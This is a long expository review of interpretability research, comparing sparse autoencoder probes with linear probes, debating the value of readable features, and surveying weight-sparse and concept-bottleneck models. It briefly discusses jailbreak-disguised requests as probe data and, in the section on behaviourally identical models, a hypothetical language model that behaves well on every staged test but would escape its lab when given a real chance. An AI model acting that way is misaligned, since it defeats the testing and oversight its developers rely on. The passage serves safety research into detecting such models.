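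The researchers assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of basic concepts such as danger and violence, and that an SAE would have a feature, or a small cluster of features, for each. A sparse probe on a few SAE features would then capture mainly these concepts, while a dense probe on every coordinate of the raw activations could more easily fit accidental patterns. They expected the dense probe to do at least as well on familiar data and the sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar data.

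The activations came from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. The training set combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. The unfamiliar test set came from other collections, including one of toxic-looking requests that models often refuse by mistake.

The researchers also disguised requests by adding jailbreaks, texts that trick a model into complying, to harmful requests, and by embedding requests in harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the request. The unfamiliar test set used different jailbreaks and harmless tasks from those in training, such as repeating the request in capitals instead of counting its words. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 familiar test examples and 3,850 unfamiliar ones. Whether a request counted as harmful did not depend on whether the model refused it.

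The score was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Probe | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense probe on raw activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Much worse, could not fit even the training set | Below the dense probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |
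| Dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.002 lower than on raw activations | 0.048 lower than on raw activations |

The sparse probes did worse on unfamiliar data, although they were predicted to have an advantage there. The researchers first suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, but further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The probe in the last row of the table was not sparse, so it could use everything the SAE had kept. It still lost accuracy, which means the SAE must have discarded relevant information. If the 0.048 drop is in AUROC, the probe would misrank about one pair in 20 instead of one in 1,000.

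The design also left no room for an SAE to win by a noticeable margin, because the dense probe scored 0.999. The researchers had said that coming close would count as a good sign, so the SAEs could have passed their test, but not Marks's, which requires a win.

The SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. In an early version, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to be a feature for question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions, while the harmful requests were all instructions. The collections differed in other formatting too, such as whether texts ended in brackets, and the researchers removed these differences before running the comparison. This also helped the dense probe, which might otherwise have relied on them, so the final scores probably understate what the SAEs contributed. In Orgad and colleagues'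 terms, this was an insight that led to a concrete action. It is less clear whether people would have taken that action without the SAEs, because a simpler method might have found the same flaw.

### A contest on 113 data sets

A single task can be a poor test of any method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with baselines on 113 data sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether an athlete plays basketball. They used the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text and repeated the core results on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

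For each data set they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and the "no" examples, and fitted an L1-penalized logistic regression to them. The baselines were five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks.

With many SAE probes to choose from, one will probably look good on the test data by luck. To guard against this, the researchers simulated a practitioner who picks the method that scores best on validation data (examples set aside for choosing) and then uses it on test data. They ran the simulation with and without SAE probes, and the difference in test scores is what the SAE probes add. Where the validation data would not have resembled the test data, they instead compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

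| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Nothing | The practitioner picks an SAE probe on 14 of 113 data sets, and the average score falls slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | "Yes" examples make up 5 to 95 per cent | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | No average gain |
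| Unfamiliar data | 8 data sets, with changes such as translation | SAE probes often do worse than logistic regression |

In the harder conditions, the practitioner chose SAE probes on up to 40 data sets, so the lack of an average gain wasn't because SAE probes were chosen too rarely.

A feature's label can be too broad, as one of the failures on unfamiliar data shows. The task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence, and the SAE had a feature that the automatic labelling described as mentions of living rooms. This feature alone scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations of them, because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

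Kantamneni and colleagues also examined an earlier report from Anthropic that SAE probes had a slight advantage on a single biology data set. That work had used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of data sets with last-token features and on 19.6 per cent with the highest values. When the researchers gave the baselines access to the whole text too, through a probe that learns how much weight to give each token, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7 per cent. More than half of the apparent advantage had come from weak baselines, which is the problem Marks warns about.

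Simpler methods also found the flaws in data sets that SAE features revealed. One SAE feature was active on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the official labels of a grammar data set were ungrammatical. Going by a majority vote of three language models, 25 per cent of the labels were wrong. But ordinary logistic regression flagged the same kind of errors. In another data set, the AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. An SAE feature pointed to this, and so did running the baseline classifier over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looking at where it was most active. SAEs still have a practical advantage, since public tools already provide labels for their features. They may also have one in principle, because a classifier gives a single direction while an SAE can list many separate features that matter.

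### Newer SAEs

Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probing scores that was not statistically significant. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) tested a new design on the same 113 data sets, using Gemma 2 2B. Their SAE did clearly better than earlier ones on another benchmark, SAEBench, but only marginally better on the 113 data sets.

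Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues write that improved SAEs, including theirs, have answered the objections of Kantamneni and colleagues, but their experiment doesn't show this. Their SAEs beat a probe on raw activations that could use only a few of the 2,304 coordinates, the same number as the SAE probe could use features. As in the rotated code for colour and size, information spread over many coordinates is easy to read with a full linear probe but hard to read with a probe limited to one or two.

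*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared a full linear probe with a standard SAE on eight text-classification data sets, using Gemma 2 2B. The probe averaged 95.6 per cent accuracy and the SAE 94.6 per cent, and the probe did better on seven of the eight data sets. The paper also tested an older, slower technique that works out the active features separately for each input, whereas an SAE uses a fixed encoder. This technique averaged 95.8 per cent, less than 0.2 percentage points above the probe, and the test used only familiar kinds of text.

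### Would perfect features have won?

Neel Nanda, a senior author of both 2025 studies, argued on X that the results are evidence against the more ambitious hopes for SAEs. He wrote that "a complete, crisp decomposition into interpretable concepts should have worked better".

Marks disagreed. He expected that even if SAEs split activations perfectly and completely into readable features, sparse probes might still not generalise much better than dense ones. Kantamneni and colleagues had listed this possibility among their study's limitations. Marks thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts from a sensible list. That claim isn't about SAEs, and he thought the arguments for it had been weak from the start.

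The three overlapping directions from the first section show how Marks could be right. A linear probe is trained to tell whether feature 1 is on. In the training data, either features 1 and 2 are on together (yes) or features 2 and 3 are (no). At strength 1, these pairs have the codes (½, 0.87) and (−1, 0). The natural probe puts its boundary midway between them and scores a code (x, y) as 1.5x + 0.87y, with positive scores meaning yes. The training codes score 1.5 and −1.5. If features 1 and 3 are then on together, a combination not seen in training, the code is (½, −0.87) and the score is 0, so the probe gives neither answer.

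Even if a decomposition showed exactly which features are on, the training data would not determine which feature a probe should use. A sparse probe limited to one feature could fit the training data equally well using the presence of feature 1 or the absence of feature 3, but only feature 1 gives the right answer on the new combination. A probe that weights both equally again favors neither answer. Someone who could read the feature labels would know which feature to use.

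Marks makes the same distinction. He objects to experiments that use the SAE only to restrict a probe to a few features. He considers it a fair test of interpretability when people read the features and decide which to allow, as in SHIFT. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three tasks with unfamiliar data. They had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were, and dropped the least relevant. This raised the score by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the tasks, but scores fell by much more than that between familiar and unfamiliar data.

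Nanda replied that he would have been content if SAEs had fallen only slightly short of the probe. The clear gap suggested to him that the SAEs had missed the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept for the model or because the SAEs are bad.

Experiments on artificial data, where the true features are known, can partly test this. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built activations from 16,384 features with overlapping directions, so that the assumptions behind SAEs hold by construction. None of the five SAE designs they trained scored perfectly, and the SAEs did poorly at probing, as they do on language models. This supports Nanda, because the SAEs did poorly even though the data contained the right concepts.

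Barin-Pacela and colleagues directly tested performance on unfamiliar data by withholding certain combinations of features from training, as in the small example above. They had a theoretical reason to expect linear probes to struggle. With a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, nonlinear methods need roughly 920 dimensions to recover the active ones and linear methods need roughly 20,000, ignoring constant factors. A typical language model has about 4,000 dimensions, which falls between the two.

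When they supplied the true feature directions and worked out which features were active for each input, a classifier on those features was about 97 per cent accurate on the withheld combinations. With up to 500 features, directions that the slower technique learned from the data gave 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe. SAEs did not consistently beat the probe at any size. Replacing the SAE's encoder with the slower inference didn't help, because the directions the SAE learned were substantially wrong.

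So a perfect decomposition can produce the benefit that the DeepMind researchers reasonably predicted, at least when the answer depends on a single feature and the new data only recombine familiar features. We don't know whether harmful intent meets these conditions. The linear probe's score of 0.999 suggests that its theoretical handicap hardly mattered for this task.

How much losing to a probe should count against SAEs depends on how likely SAEs that had found the model's concepts were to match it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you give even odds that SAEs have found those concepts. If SAEs with the right concepts would match the probe nine times in ten and SAEs with the wrong ones twice in ten, a loss lowers the probability to about 11 per cent. If SAEs with the right concepts would match it only three times in ten, and the other figure stays the same, a loss lowers the probability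 only to about 47 per cent. Marks's argument moves us towards the second case, and I find it convincing for the sparse probes taken alone.

The argument doesn't apply to the dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction, which could use any number of features and still lost accuracy. That result supports Nanda, because it shows that, whatever the merits of sparse probes, these SAEs left out information that the model represented and the task required.

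Nanda also cited disappointing attempts to use SAEs for other difficult kinds of probing, for removing knowledge from models and for steering. He thought that if SAEs were a great advance, good uses for them should be easier to find.

Marks replied that some of this evidence applies to interpretability methods in general, not only SAEs. He doesn't count a probe as an interpretability method if people use it only as a classifier and never look at its direction. When such a probe performs best, he concludes that the task needs interpretability of any kind less than researchers thought.

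He also thought that researchers had been choosing the wrong tasks, and that interpretability should have its best chance where nobody can collect data that isolate the unwanted behaviour. For example, a model might give the answer it takes to be correct, or the answer it expects the person checking it to think correct. If the two answers agree on every labelled example, no probe trained on those examples can distinguish the two behaviours, but someone who can read the model's features might. One commenter doubted that this would come up often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

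## The view that readable features are worth having without better accuracy

Where no labelled example can separate a good model from a bad one, accuracy can't rank the two, so features that do nothing for accuracy might still help someone choose between them. Marks and other researchers have argued along these lines, and their reasoning comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some questions concern what a model computes, not whether its outputs are right.
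2. Two models can agree on every available input and still differ on such a question.
3. To answer the question then, someone has to read the models' internal states.
4. Reading is easier when the states separate into parts that people can name.
5. So separation has value even when accuracy stays the same.

The fourth premise is the weakest because people can accept that someone has to look inside a model and still prefer to use a probe, examine the model's ordinary neurons, or train the model to describe itself.

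### Questions that accuracy doesn't settle

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton argued that people ask for interpretability when the score they train on differs from what they want. One of his examples is a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It learned that asthma lowered the risk, which was true in the records because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have given those patients low priority, and the model's accuracy on the records did not reveal this problem.

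Marks distinguishes overseeing a model's behaviour, which means judging its inputs and outputs, from overseeing its computation, which means checking whether it reached its output in the intended way. Scoring a model on an exam or checking whether it flatters users is oversight of behaviour. Marks expects ordinary machine learning to work better than interpretability whenever a fault is easy to provoke and recognise, because developers can then train it away with examples. He would reserve interpretability for cases where developers lack such examples or can't judge them.

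He doesn't value the intended computation for its own sake. He thinks people who say they do are confused, because their examples always end with a model doing something bad on some input. On his reading, the first premise is still about outputs, but on inputs nobody has tried yet, which makes it hard to deny.

### Models that agree wherever anyone can check

In Marks's simplest example, a developer trains a pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays. Every X-ray of an ill patient comes from hospital A, and every X-ray of a healthy patient comes from hospital B. A classifier that recognises hospital A, perhaps from a marker in the corner of the image, then scores as well as one that recognises pneumonia.

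| X-ray | Classifier that reads the lungs | Classifier that reads the hospital | Available to the developer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ill patient, hospital A | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Yes |
| Healthy patient, hospital B | Healthy | Healthy | Yes |
| Ill patient, hospital B | Pneumonia | Healthy | No |
| Healthy patient, hospital A | Healthy | Pneumonia | No |

Images of the two missing kinds would settle the matter, but getting them might mean moving sick patients between hospitals.

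Marks stated the general problem in *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers* (2024). Two classifiers are behaviourally identical on a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. The task is to work out which is more accurate on all the inputs that matter, without any labelled input on which they disagree. In a relaxed version, the developer may see inputs on which they disagree, but not the correct labels. She could then look at an X-ray from hospital B on which the classifiers differ, but she wouldn't know whether the patient was ill.

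Marks's more worrying case is a language model that behaves well until it is certain it has a real chance to do catastrophic harm, such as escaping from the lab that made it. Testers can stage such chances, but the model may recognise every staged one and so behave exactly like a harmless model on every input they can produce. Marks thinks the two models should still differ internally, because only the dangerous one keeps track of whether it is being tested, and changing its conclusion about that would change its behaviour.

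He grants that exact agreement is unrealistic for most models. Where their outputs differ, people can't judge which is better. Enough money would solve the X-ray problem, but it wouldn't help with a model that recognises every staged test, because by construction no behavioural test could detect such a model.

### Does anyone have to look inside?

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers behaviour especially poor evidence about deceit. He compares looking for deceit by talking to a model with asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answers may reveal something, but nobody should rely on them. He attributes many of the risks of AI to people's inability to see why a model does what it does, and he wants a kind of brain scan that would detect lying, power-seeking and other faults. Opacity also prevents some everyday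 uses of AI. Where the law requires lenders to explain a mortgage decision, they can't use a model they can't explain, however accurate it is.

Researchers can often avoid examining a model's internal states. Marks advises trying better data or better judges of the outputs first, since these are usually simpler. His team at Anthropic also looks for good ways to question models about their reasoning and motives, according to *Samuel Marks*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. So the claim that someone has to read the internal states is too strong as a general rule. It holds when the outputs can't distinguish the models, but that is hard to know in advance.

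A different objection concerns how useful a reading of a model's internals is once someone has it. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that evidence from a model's internals must rest at least partly on behaviour to convince other people. It allows that a reading could suffice if it looked malign and also predicted what the model did. But if two models behave identically, their behaviour can't support a reading that only one is dangerous. An inspector might be right about which one it is and still fail to persuade the company that wants to release it. On this view, a reading is most useful when it leads to an input on which the models behave differently, because that behaviour can persuade others.

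### Are nameable parts easier to read?

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, compares understanding a network to using a debugger. A programmer who looks for a bug by printing a few values on each run learns a little at a time and may be misled. With a debugger, she can stop the program and inspect its state directly, and she may quickly see that several of her assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks a mechanistic understanding of a network would help in the same way, especially when hypotheses are hard to tell apart from outside, as when asking whether a model is scheming.

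A debugger is helpful partly because it lists variables under names that the programmer chose. The same memory printed as raw numbers would give her just as much access but far less help. A network's activations are like the raw numbers because they come without names, so the comparison with a debugger favours separated features only if people can name them correctly.

Marks doubts that inspecting features can always reveal what a classifier has learned. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are labelled using the texts that activate them and the words they make more likely, which are again inputs and outputs, though of a smaller part of the model. If a classifier recognises what clever people believe instead of what is true, an inspector may find features for both. The two features are active together on every statement that people can check, so telling them apart may be as hard as telling a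 classifier for truth from one for clever people's beliefs.

The X-ray case is easier. A feature for hospital A's marker and a feature for pneumonia are active on exactly the same images, but one responds to the corner of the image and the other to the lungs, so an inspector can tell them apart without any new images. Marks made the same point about gender in the biographies he used to test SHIFT, where some features were active only on female pronouns. The data wouldn't rule out that such a feature means "a female pronoun that refers to a nurse", but he calls that a crazy hypothesis. Separation helps an inspector when the wanted and unwanted concepts activate features on different parts of the input. When those parts are the same, as with truth and expert opinion, Marks hopes to interpret a feature by which other features in the network it depends on and which it affects.

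The rivals to separated features have different weaknesses:

- A probe can look for any concept that people have labelled examples of. A probe for the hospital, trained only on the developer's X-rays, would have the same confusion as the classifier, because hospital and illness coincide there. With images from elsewhere it would probably work well, but the developer must already suspect the hospital.
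- Ordinary neurons may be good enough. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons in the MLP layers, where the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron, are as sparse a set of features as an SAE's. That removes one reason for learning a separate list. But sparse only means that few neurons are active or matter at a time, and each may still be polysemantic.
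- A model can learn to report on itself. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained many copies of a model to have different known behaviours, then trained one small set of extra weights that makes every copy state what it learned. The extra weights also worked on models trained in very different ways, and they gave the best results so far on an existing auditing benchmark. Nobody has to read a feature. Whether the method would work on a model that had learned to hide a goal from its makers is uncertain, since the researchers chose the behaviours it was trained on.

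So the fourth premise is true in some cases, but it probably fails in the ones that worry Marks most. People who hold this view can reply that separated features only need to help when inspectors don't know what to probe for and can't trust the model's self-reports. Auditing games can test whether the features help inspectors in those cases.

Gao also wants mechanistic understanding because it should outlast current models. He compares safety methods that work for unknown reasons to fixing software by changing settings at random until the fault goes away. Someone who knows why a fix works has some warning of when it will stop working. One reader replied that full understanding is unattainable because AI systems absorb more detail about the world than any person can hold. The reader argued that even answering one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere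 in the model spoils the answer. The reader also saw little difference between Gao's ambitious programme and the practical one if Gao settles for partial understanding that is merely more robust than the alternatives. Gao grants that full understanding might be impossible, and reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of it he can think of.

Researchers differ on how reliable interpretability will become. Amodei wrote in 2025 that he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Discussing what use a complete list of a model's concepts would be, he acknowledged that a gap remained between theory and practical value. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda says current techniques are obviously unreliable, but he is much less confident about what future research could achieve.

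### Understanding as an end in itself

Some people would value understanding AI systems even if it never exposed a fault. Amodei ends his essay by saying that "we deserve to understand our own creations" before they transform our lives. This claim is separate from the five-step argument and does not depend on hidden faults or identical models.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, for ideas that human players lacked. They looked for directions in its activations that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected, and favoured directions that used few coordinates. They kept a concept only if another copy of the program could learn from it and it was new compared with human games. They then tested four grandmasters on positions that illustrated the concepts, showed them AlphaZero's choices,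 and tested them again on new positions. All four did better the second time, but the sample was very small, and practice on that kind of position may explain some of the gain.

The concepts were useful, but not for improving AlphaZero or checking it for faults. They were also new, so they had no names yet and the players had to learn them from examples. A feature can evidently be worth separating before anyone can label it.

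In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that interpretability is only a means to ends such as justified decisions and freedom from discrimination, and that people can often reach those ends in other ways. A bank worried about discrimination, for instance, can check its training data and compare its error rates across groups. This is a good objection to anyone who recommends readable features for fairness without comparing them with such checks. It has less force against Schut and colleagues, because people there wanted the knowledge inside the model, though the grandmasters presumably wanted it in order to play better.

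People often defend scientific understanding in the same way. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts compares AI researchers who see no need for theories to epidemiologists who see no need for genetics, and he points out that number theory looked irrelevant until modern encryption. In both cases he defends understanding by its eventual uses. He admits that he has no success story from AI safety. When users found that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become extremely flattering, developers detected and fixed the problem through the model's behaviour, as far as the public knows.

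Someone who only wants to know how these systems work can accept all of Krishnan's argument and still value readable features. But then the research competes with the rest of science for funding, and a company's safety budget isn't the obvious source.

### What readable models cost

An SAE doesn't change the model, so lost accuracy is mainly a concern when developers build separation into the model itself. Marks repeats a question he attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which asks whether you would rather have an AI doctor that is 99 per cent accurate or one that is 95 per cent accurate and fully interpretable. Most people would choose the more accurate one, and this is reasonable because the interpretable doctor makes five errors in every 100 cases while the other makes one. People reading the interpretable doctor's reasoning would have to correct four of its five errors, without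 adding any, to match the other's accuracy. The argument for separation at equal accuracy doesn't justify a loss of that size.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks interpretable models are often just as accurate as opaque ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation fitted afterwards to an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, since one that always matched the model would be the model itself. She would rather use a model that people can read from the start. One of her examples is a few rules about age, sex and past offences, which predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use. The inputs to these rules already have names, but developers of image and language models have to find the nameable parts first, and Rudin's examples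 from tables of data don't show much about whether doing so reduces accuracy.

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, are an early attempt at this. The network first predicts a list of named concepts, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Koh and colleagues reported accuracy competitive with that of ordinary networks on knee X-rays and on identifying birds. Developers need training examples with labels for every concept, and the list has to contain everything the answer depends on. This is feasible for identifying birds but much harder for general text.

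#### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) simplified the network's connections without specifying which concepts it should use. They trained small language models to predict the next token in Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually lowered the fraction of weights they kept, from all of them to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which made it harder for the network to spread one concept over many neurons.

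To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of the network's parts and the connections between them) that still did the task well when every other part was frozen at its average value. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense (ordinary) models that predicted code equally well.

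One task is closing a Python string, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens, uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Following a circuit like this took a researcher about a day, and the team had picked three that looked simple. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over parts that also do other jobs.

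Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of comparable capability. At a fixed size, a sparser model is more readable but worse at its task. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is better in both respects, but the researchers couldn't keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the heavy computation and the difficulty of scaling both remain. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the leading models. They propose building sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and studying them for patterns that may also occur in dense models.

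The researchers who built the most readable language models don't propose replacing ordinary models with them. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao writes that weight sparsity comes at a "terrible cost". He considers having to train a new model a drawback, but accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

There is some doubt about how clean the circuits in weight-sparse models are. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on simple English stories and mostly found smaller circuits in the sparse models too. He then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which "when leo went to the woods," should be followed by "is" and the same sentence about Rita by "when". The search still found a circuit of about 30 parts that did the task with over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about ten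 parts for a sensible version of the task. The circuits it finds for real tasks may therefore also not reflect how the model does them.

Another of Drori's tests asked for the right pronoun in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two people in the search examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could find the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. The model gave the right pronoun 81 per cent of the time when both people had the same gender, so it wasn't just taking the opposite of the second person's gender. Yet many of the 77 successful searches returned a circuit that did only that. Drori attributes this to the search rather than to sparse training. He also set unused parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, and he suspects that averages would have given larger but more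 faithful circuits.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided that search. They deleted one weight at a time, saw where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. Then they tested the rule on new text. Suppose that deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies should undo most of the damage, say 0.008, and restoring it only elsewhere should undo little, say 0.001. The rule then scores 0.8 on the first check and 0.9 on the second. It passes, because the lower of the two is at least 0.75. (A rule that applies to more than half of the text fails automatically.)

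By the strictest count, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in one sparse model and 9.6 per cent in another had a short description that passed, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense models. Sparse training therefore makes a network's parts more readable, and this result doesn't depend on the method that Drori criticised. But at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in each sparse model had no such description.

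#### A language model built around named concepts

A start-up, Guide Labs, claims a much lower price. It released Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, in February 2026. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. After the model's last layer, a concept module rewrites the final activations h as a sum of three parts:

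h = k + u + ε

Here k is a mixture of concepts from a list of more than 33,000 that have names, u is a mixture of learned concepts without names, and ε is whatever is left over. The score of each possible next token y is a weighted sum of these activations with weights W_y, so it splits exactly into three contributions:

score(y) = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

An inspector can therefore see how much each named concept raised or lowered the score of any token.

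To measure how much the concept module worsens performance, Madsen and colleagues trained small models on the same data with and without it, over about a thousandfold range of computation. In ordinary language models, the lowest loss at a given amount of computation C fell in proportion to C^−0.060 without the module and C^−0.070 with it. Over a thousandfold increase in computation, the concept models' loss therefore improves by about 7 per cent relative to the others. The researchers think this is mainly because the smallest concept models start at a disadvantage, since the module makes up about 89 per cent of a model with ten million parameters but only about 4 per cent of Steerling-8B.

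Steerling-8B itself came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of other developers' open models that used two to 16 times more computation. This is a respectable result, but those models also differ in their data and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts on performance. All of these figures come from the company that makes the model.

The concept module also gives a weaker kind of readability than a sparse circuit does. It sits after an otherwise opaque network, so it describes the network's final state but not how the network reached it. One of the company's measures, the share of the prediction that passes through the concept module, includes unnamed concepts as well as named ones. For example, if the named concepts contribute 1 to a token's score, the unnamed concepts 3 and the remainder 0.5, the measure is 89 per cent, although the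 named concepts contribute only 22 per cent.

A writer on LessWrong worried, in a post about *Steerling-8B*, that training a model to match concept labels may make it look interpretable while the labelled concepts have no effect on its decisions. The exact sum answers part of this worry, since every concept in it changes the scores. But a direction can affect a score without meaning what its label says. To check for this, Madsen and colleagues had a language model judge whether the tokens each concept promotes fit its name. The match improved as the models grew, although training didn't directly reward it.

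Concept modules add parameters to a model, and the increase is easiest to see in tiny models. In experiments for *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), a plain language model had 4.21 million parameters, and a version with a concept bottleneck and 623 concepts had 4.92 million, or 17 per cent more.

| Approach | What people can read | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE added after training | A learned list of features, with some of the activations unexplained | None to the model's accuracy; computation to train the SAE |
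| Weight-sparse transformer | Small circuits for simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times more computation at comparable capability |
| Concept bottleneck in a tiny language model | 623 named concepts | 17 per cent more parameters |
| Scaled-down Steerling in the same experiments | Named and unnamed concepts | 44 per cent more parameters |
| Steerling-8B | Over 33,000 named concepts, plus unnamed ones | About 4 per cent of parameters; benchmark average within about 10 per cent of models that used 2 to 16 times more computation |

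At present, SAEs and concept modules need little compute but leave most of a model's computation uninterpreted. Weight-sparse models make the computation itself readable, but they need far too much compute for a commercial model. People who think readability is worth having at equal accuracy can consistently support SAEs and concept modules. To justify weight-sparse models, they also need Gao's argument that what researchers learn from small readable models will carry over to large ones.

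### Do readable features make models more robust?

If separated features made models harder to fool, that would partly make up for the loss in performance. There is a theoretical reason to expect this. When three features have directions 120 degrees apart, as in the first section, reading off feature 1 gives x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the strengths of the features. An attacker who can shift every feature by a small amount e can change this reading by e + ½e + ½e = 2e, but by only e if the directions are at right angles. Elhage and colleagues found that small malicious changes to the input did more damage to their toy models once superposition appeared.

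Qi Zhang and colleagues claimed a broader benefit in *Beyond Interpretability* (2024). They compared more and less monosemantic features, mostly in image models, and found that the more monosemantic ones performed better with noisy inputs, wrong labels, few examples, and unfamiliar kinds of data. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes on language models had no advantage over the baselines with wrong labels or unfamiliar data. The settings differ too much for either result to refute the other, but the evidence that robustness comes with readable features is weakest for language models, where most people now want such features.

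Gao and colleagues found a weakness in a weight-sparse model by reading one of its circuits, which decides whether to close a nested Python list with two brackets or a flat list with one. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far, so the signal weakens as the text gets longer. One opening bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, and one in 100 gives 0.01. The researchers predicted that a long enough nested list would make the model close only one bracket, and it did. The same kind of input caused the same error in dense models of similar capability, so the readable model was no more robust. But reading its circuit gave the researchers a test that anyone can run on a model they can't read.

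## Do separated features help people find what a model has learned?

Gao and colleagues found the bracket error by reading a circuit, but they had built that model to be readable. People inspecting an ordinary model have to rely on a code extracted from it. Separated features help them only if people understand a separated code better than a mixed one, and if that understanding leads them to faults they would otherwise miss. Researchers have studied understanding with small image models, and fault-finding mostly with language models in which they had planted the fault themselves.

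### Rebuilding images with sliders

Disentanglement researchers usually inferred how readable a code was from scores computed without human participants. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) asked people to use the codes instead. They took models that turn a code of five or ten numbers into an image or a curve, and gave each participant one control per number, usually a slider. The screen showed the output of the current settings and a target made from a different code. Participants had to adjust the controls until the two reached 90 per cent agreement for simple shapes and curves, or 75 per cent for handwritten digits. They could skip a target after trying for 30 seconds (45 for digits).

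A person who knows that one slider changes size and another changes position can set them in turn, but if every slider changes both, she has to find the right settings by trial and error.

For the shapes and the curves, the researchers compared the true factors that generated the data, the code of a VAE, and the code of a plain autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild its input without any pressure to separate features. Fifteen people worked with the shapes and fifteen with the curves, and each tried all three codes. Another 105 people rebuilt digits, 15 for each of seven models. All were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

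| Data | Five-number code | DCI disentanglement score | Targets rebuilt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapes | Plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% |
| Shapes | VAE | 0.40 | 51% |
| Shapes | True factors | 1.00 | 75% |
| Curves | Plain autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% |
| Curves | VAE | 0.40 | 63% |
| Curves | True factors | 1.00 | 83% |
| Digits | Plain autoencoder | Unknown | 38% |
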